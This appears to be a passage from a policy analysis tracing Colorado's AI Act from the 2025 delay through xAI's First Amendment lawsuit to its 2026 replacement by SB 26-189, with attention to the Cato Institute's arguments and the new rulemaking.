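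Legislators introduced four competing AI bills, which Simon describes in *Colorado's AI Act*. One would have replaced the law with antidiscrimination rules that applied regardless of technology, and another would have limited it to employment and public safety. The main contest was between HB 1008, a near-total repeal with minimal disclosure requirements, and SB 4, Rodriguez's proposed replacement. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) reports that industry groups supported HB 1008 while consumer advocates supported SB 4.

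Rodriguez's bill would have reduced some obligations for businesses and state agencies while keeping disclosure rules and giving people rights over their data. During the session he made further concessions, dropping a requirement that deployers tell a rejected applicant which 20 personal characteristics had most influenced the decision and offering to delay the existing law by three months.

By Sunday night, August 24, Democratic leaders thought they had the framework of a deal. It failed over joint and several liability, which would have made a developer and a deployer each fully liable for a violation. The vendor of a credit-scoring model could have faced the full penalty for discrimination that arose partly from how a lender used the model. Rodriguez had removed provisions that would have protected companies in some circumstances, and industry lobbyists considered the resulting exposure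 unacceptable. He withdrew the liability provision on Monday, but by then he could not restore the agreement.

He replaced the text of SB 4 (SB25B-004) with a provision moving the act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House passed it 48–14 and the Senate 29–3, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). All but two of the opponents were Democrats, and several accused the legislature of giving in to technology companies. Titone, who had cosponsored the bill when it was a full rewrite of the act, withdrew her name and voted against it. Polis signed the delay on August 28, HR Dive reported.

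### Lobbying or a defective law?

Oduro, policy manager at the research group Data & Society, blamed the delay on intensive lobbying. She argued that businesses had for years used warnings about "stifling innovation" to block even modest AI rules, and that they now had another legislative session to weaken Colorado's. There is good evidence of heavy lobbying. An Axios Denver analysis cited by Simon found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill.

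But lobbying does not fully explain the delay. Governor Polis and Attorney General Weiser had asked for a longer one in May, and Polis's office said that school districts, universities and hospitals also supported one. Before the session, the R Street Institute noted that Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, had called it "problematic" and said "it needs to be fixed". Industry pressure may have influenced some of these people, but hospitals and school districts had their own reasons to worry about the cost of compliance.

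Huddleston's only known comment on the delay was a sentence in her September filing that attributed it "in part to the law's cost". This is probably true, but her source was a Politico newsletter from August 11, ten days before the session began, so it could help explain why officials wanted to revise the law but not why the negotiations failed. The immediate cause of that failure was a liability provision that SB 24-205 did not contain. The delay is therefore weak evidence either for Cato's view that the original law was too expensive or for the view that the law was sound and only lobbying stood in its way.

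Cato seems to have taken no public position on HB 1008 or Rodriguez's rewrite. Other think tanks addressed the session more directly. For example, *Revisiting Colorado's AI Law* (Mandel, 2025), from the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, supported a delay.

Simon thought the industry had won very little, because every requirement in the law survived. He predicted that wholesale changes would become practically impossible as the new date approached, but the legislature repealed the law the following May.

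### Cato and Trump's executive order

Late in 2025 the Trump administration considered acting against state AI laws without Congress. While its executive order was still a draft, a post from the Cato Institute supported federal preemption and called state regulation of AI models, "such as that enacted in Colorado", particularly problematic. The post warned that a company might withdraw a product from the whole country to avoid breaking one state's law.

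The post misdescribed SB 24-205 as a set of "model-level" rules, in contrast to laws on specific applications such as hiring. The act itself applied to specific uses, including hiring. The post also differed from Levine on sandboxes, warning that they too could become a patchwork if a company needed separate approval in each state, so states would have to recognize one another's decisions.

Despite its criticism of Colorado, the post expressed reservations about the draft order. It acknowledged that the Justice Department could already consider suing states, but objected to attaching conditions to federal broadband money because this resembled legislation by executive order. A later president could also revoke an order quickly. The post argued that a law passed by Congress would be better, with limits on the power it gave federal agencies.

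Weiser called the threatened withholding of funds illegal and promised to sue if the administration adopted the draft. In December, Trump signed an order that criticized Colorado's law by name. According to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025), the state went ahead with its law anyway, and its leaders still hoped to agree on changes before June 30.

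## 2026: the free-speech argument, the xAI lawsuit and the law's replacement

Colorado's legislators had still not amended the law when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, to stop him from enforcing it. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that SB 24-205 violated the First Amendment by interfering with what the company's large language model, Grok, generates and by forcing the company to disclose how it dealt with bias. It also alleges that the law regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by favoring some kinds of discrimination. In describing the opposition to the law, xAI quoted a Cato post that warned of a "disruptive state patchwork".

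Cato had largely stayed out of Colorado's fights over amending the law, but it took xAI's side within two weeks of the lawsuit. In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, published on April 22, Inserra (2026) argued that the lawsuit deserved to succeed. He said the First Amendment protects developers' choices about which data to train a chatbot on, how to weight different information and what restrictions to impose, because these choices are "functionally identical" to those of a newspaper's editorial board.

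Inserra then accused Colorado of viewpoint discrimination, or treating speech differently based on the opinion it expresses. US courts almost always strike down laws that do this. He wrote that Colorado would punish AI tools for some discriminatory outputs while exempting discrimination intended "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". He expected developers to protect themselves by restricting lawful speech, because people use AI in countless ways. He added that conservative states could pass similar laws against outputs they disliked.

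### Whether an AI system's output is speech

Inserra relied on several Supreme Court decisions. In *Hurley* (1995), the Court held that Massachusetts could not use its antidiscrimination law to make the organizers of a Boston parade include a gay group. Inserra cited it because the Court protected speakers who combine many voices without a single clear message, as he thought AI tools do. In the *NetChoice* cases (2024), the Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. The majority's reasoning favored the companies, but the Court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the Florida and Texas laws at issue were constitutional. Inserra nevertheless wrote that the decision "rebuffed" the laws.

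He also cited two cases that Colorado lost at the Supreme Court. In *303 Creative* (2023), the Court held that the state could not force a designer to create wedding websites expressing messages she disagreed with. In *Chiles* (2026), it ruled 8–1 for a Christian counselor who had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy.

These decisions strongly support protection for the choices behind Grok's answers about politics or history. xAI also answered the objection that software has no free-speech rights by citing a 1965 decision that protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreign senders had no First Amendment rights.

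It is less clear that the First Amendment protects a credit score or a ranking of job applicants. Colorado had accepted in *303 Creative* that the designer's work was expressive, so the Court did not have to decide whether it was. The Court has long allowed laws against discriminatory conduct even when the conduct involves words. It explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. *Chiles* shows that a state can't avoid the First Amendment simply by regulating a profession, but a counselor's conversation with a client is more like a chat with Grok than a credit score that a lender compares with a cutoff.

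xAI had already lost in California before it sued Colorado, according to The Fulcrum's *xAI Pushes Free Speech Theory Into New AI Lawsuits*, an opinion article critical of the company's position.

### What the law counted as discrimination

Inserra quoted the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, including the word "unlawful", but gave that word little weight. He described the law as punishing speech that Colorado "believes to be bad forms of discrimination". On the most natural reading, the definition covered only treatment or impact that some other law prohibited, so the state's beliefs were not enough. An essay by Grok attacking affirmative action, for example, would not unlawfully deny anyone a job or a loan.

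xAI argued that the definition covered "raw statistical imbalances" even when nobody intended to discriminate. Polis had expressed a similar concern when he signed the law, writing that it regulated results regardless of intent. But federal employment law already covers disparate impact, and a statistical difference alone doesn't settle the matter there, because an employer can defend a test that is related to the job and necessary for the business.

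Inserra's quotation of the exemption left out an important phrase. Under Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024), the system's "sole purpose" had to be "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for one of those two reasons, so the exemption did not cover every kind of discrimination that might increase diversity. HR Dive had also read the exemption as a provision about applicant pools.

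A Denver engineering firm that gets few applications from women might use an AI tool to find qualified women at colleges where it has never recruited, then invite them to apply. The exemption applies if the firm uses the tool only to expand its applicant pool in this way, not to choose among applicants.

If the firm has the tool rank the applicants and add five points to every woman's score, the exemption should not apply, because the extra points bring in no new applicants. A man who lost the job because of those points would probably have a claim under federal civil-rights law, and the firm's use of the tool would then count as algorithmic discrimination under SB 24-205. Inserra's version of the exemption suggests that it would not.

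A tool that showed a job advertisement only to women would be a harder case. It might attract women who would not otherwise have applied, but it would also hide the job from men. If Colorado excused this but penalized a firm that advertised only to men, xAI would have a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment. However, the exemption did not always favor the same groups. A hospital whose nurses were nearly all women could have used it to recruit men. The exemption also applied only to the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, so an employer that used it could still have faced a claim under other civil-rights laws.

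Even if a court had found the exemption unconstitutional, it might have left the rest of the act in place. In *Barr*, a 2020 decision that xAI cited, the Supreme Court found that an exception to a robocall ban violated the First Amendment, so it removed the exception and kept the ban.

### Whether the law covered Grok

xAI said that Grok was a high-risk system because people used it as a substantial factor in consequential decisions. The complaint gives a mixed picture of whether this was true. The terms for the consumer version prohibited customers from using it to make "high-stakes automated decisions" about such things as credit, jobs and housing. The terms for businesses did not expressly prohibit this, and xAI said it was gaining customers who would use Grok to help make decisions about lending, insurance and housing.

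Coverage therefore depended on how someone used Grok. SB 24-205 excluded chatbots that provide information and answer questions if the developer's use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, but not when the chatbot was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A bank that had Grok rank loan applicants would have been using a high-risk system, but a student who asked it about the Civil War would not have been. Inserra warned more broadly of legal risks for Google's AI summaries, Midjourney's images and "every other AI tool of expression and knowledge", though few ordinary uses of these tools involve deciding whether a Coloradan gets a job or a loan.

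The exclusion gives his argument some support, though, because it rewarded developers for prohibiting "harmful" content, a much broader category than illegal discrimination.

xAI also raised a fair question about minor uses. It gave the example of a judge who has an AI system put applicants for a clerkship into a spreadsheet with their law schools and grades. The spreadsheet might count as content "used as a basis" for a decision, although the act's vague exclusion for narrow procedural tasks might have protected the judge.

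### Whether developers would have restricted lawful speech

Inserra's prediction depends only partly on the exemption, because unclear rules backed by heavy penalties can also make companies cautious about lawful answers. xAI gave the example of a developer trying to reduce gender bias by adding "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contains "he worked as an engineer". Such a change could affect Grok's answers to everyone, including people who never use it for hiring.

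But Inserra exaggerated the duty when he wrote that developers would have to look for "all the various ways their tool could be used illegally". The duty of care covered risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI could have prohibited business customers from using Grok in hiring, though it would have lost some sales. It could also have offered employers a separately configured version. The company argued that every way of complying meant changing the model's training data, architecture or fine-tuning, but its own examples included changing the system prompt, the instructions a developer adds to each query. A developer can give a hiring product different instructions from a public chatbot.

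Some self-censorship was plausible, especially by companies that sell one general model for many purposes. But Inserra gave no example of a lawful answer that a developer would have had to withhold.

### The interstate-commerce claim

Inserra left most of the interstate-commerce question to a companion post by Huddleston on the patchwork of state laws and the Dormant Commerce Clause. This constitutional doctrine limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden commerce between states. xAI, which is based in California and has no Colorado offices, argued that the act could apply wherever a developer built or used a system if it affected even one Colorado resident, and that the burdens on interstate commerce far outweighed any local benefit.

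a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, makes a similar argument about state AI bills in general. It says they impose large costs outside the state and give model developers few ways to reduce them. It also acknowledges that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the doctrine. In 2023 the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs.

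After that decision, it was not enough for xAI to show that Colorado's law would affect its engineers in California. The company had customers in Colorado, and the act applied only to firms doing business there. The claim about excessive burdens was more promising, but xAI would have needed good evidence of the law's costs to win it, and critics had struggled to provide such evidence in 2025.

### The court order and the repeal

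The Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit on April 24, and the court allowed it. The department based its complaint on the Equal Protection Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), so it supported xAI without endorsing Inserra's free-speech argument.

On April 27 the court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) calls the order a stay and explains that the court halted enforcement because new legislation was likely to replace the act, without ruling on the merits.

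Work on that legislation had begun before xAI sued, though the lawsuit may have made legislators act faster. In October 2025, Polis convened a working group that included technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. On March 17, 2026, before the lawsuit, the group published a proposal that would have removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the provision xAI later objected to most. Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and it passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

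### What the new law changed

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology, which it defines as technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or recommendation, to help someone make a decision about a person. Its main duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
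|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision, whether or not it uses AI |
| Discrimination | A new duty of reasonable care | No new duty of care; existing antidiscrimination law applies |
| Developers | Documentation on uses, data, limitations, bias testing and discrimination risks, plus a public summary | Documentation on uses, data, limitations and human review, plus notice of important updates |
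| Deployers' internal work | Risk-management program and yearly impact assessments | Records for three years, but no required program or assessment |
| Reports of discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Notice to the person affected | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, data correction and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, data correction, and human review where commercially reasonable |
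| Fixing violations | A defense for some firms that found and fixed their own violations | Usually 60 days to fix a violation after notice, until 2030 |

The new law meets most of Inserra's objections to the old one. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, and it relies on existing antidiscrimination law, as he had recommended. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their use policy prohibits such use. The consumer version of Grok would probably qualify with little change to its terms, but a version sold to lenders for choosing borrowers would not. This exclusion is easier to reconcile with free speech than the old one, because the policy has to restrict how people use a chatbot's answers instead of what the answers contain. The judge's spreadsheet would probably be excluded too, since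 the law doesn't cover tools used only to organize information for human review.

Developers can still be liable for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly directed courts to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is not liable under this provision if a customer used its product in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to. These rules largely resolved the dispute over shared liability that had ended the August 2025 negotiations.

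Colorado also addressed much of Levine's concern about compliance costs by dropping the impact assessments and risk-management programs. But some businesses may face new duties. Arnold & Porter warned that the broader definition of technology could cover conventional scoring tools that a law limited to AI would not cover. Health-care providers are exempt from most of the requirements, except when they make employment decisions.

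Under SB 26-189, the Denver car-loan applicant would keep most of her rights. The lender would have to explain the model's role within 30 days, and she could correct the rental records and ask for a human review. But the lender would not have to check each year whether the model rejected applicants of one national origin more often than others. She could not detect such a pattern from her own refusal, so the law would lower the lender's costs but increase the risk that discrimination goes unnoticed.

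Of Cato's objections, Colorado's replacement law did least to address the patchwork of state rules. Unlike Colorado, California gives consumers a right to opt out of automated decisions, and Connecticut passed its own law on AI in employment in 2026. An employer using the same software in all three states has to check three sets of rules. However, Colorado's list of excluded software closely resembles California's, which suggests that states can reduce some differences without waiting for Congress.

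### The FTC and the attorney general's rules

On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency argued that the new law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one and that federal law might preempt it. The FTC thought the liability provisions would pressure developers to change their models' outputs, possibly in ways that violated the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

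This objection is weaker against the new law than against SB 24-205. Existing antidiscrimination law would put similar pressure on developers even if Colorado had never passed SB 26-189, at least where developers were already liable under it. A policy statement also would not settle preemption, which courts would have to decide.

xAI's lawsuit was still pending in May, and Davis Wright Tremaine noted that it could delay the new law. But the April complaint attacked the duty of care and an exemption that the legislature had since repealed, so xAI would need different arguments against the replacement.

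Weiser had until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on explanations and human review. His office published its first draft on August 11 and sought comments on how much an output must affect a decision before the output "materially influences" that decision. The office offered both a low and a high threshold, according to the Chinese-language news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). The choice could matter for a lender whose loan officers see a score but seldom follow it.

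A revised draft followed on October 6. Weiser's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, pointed out in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise would not bind later enforcement decisions. He asked for an estimate of compliance costs and at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the date firms must comply. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, which EPIC supported in testimony at the October 26 hearing.

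Cato seems to have published no comment on SB 26-189 or the draft rules. It had returned to federal policy by November 13, when Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a presidential veto gave the incoming Congress a reason to regulate AI lightly.
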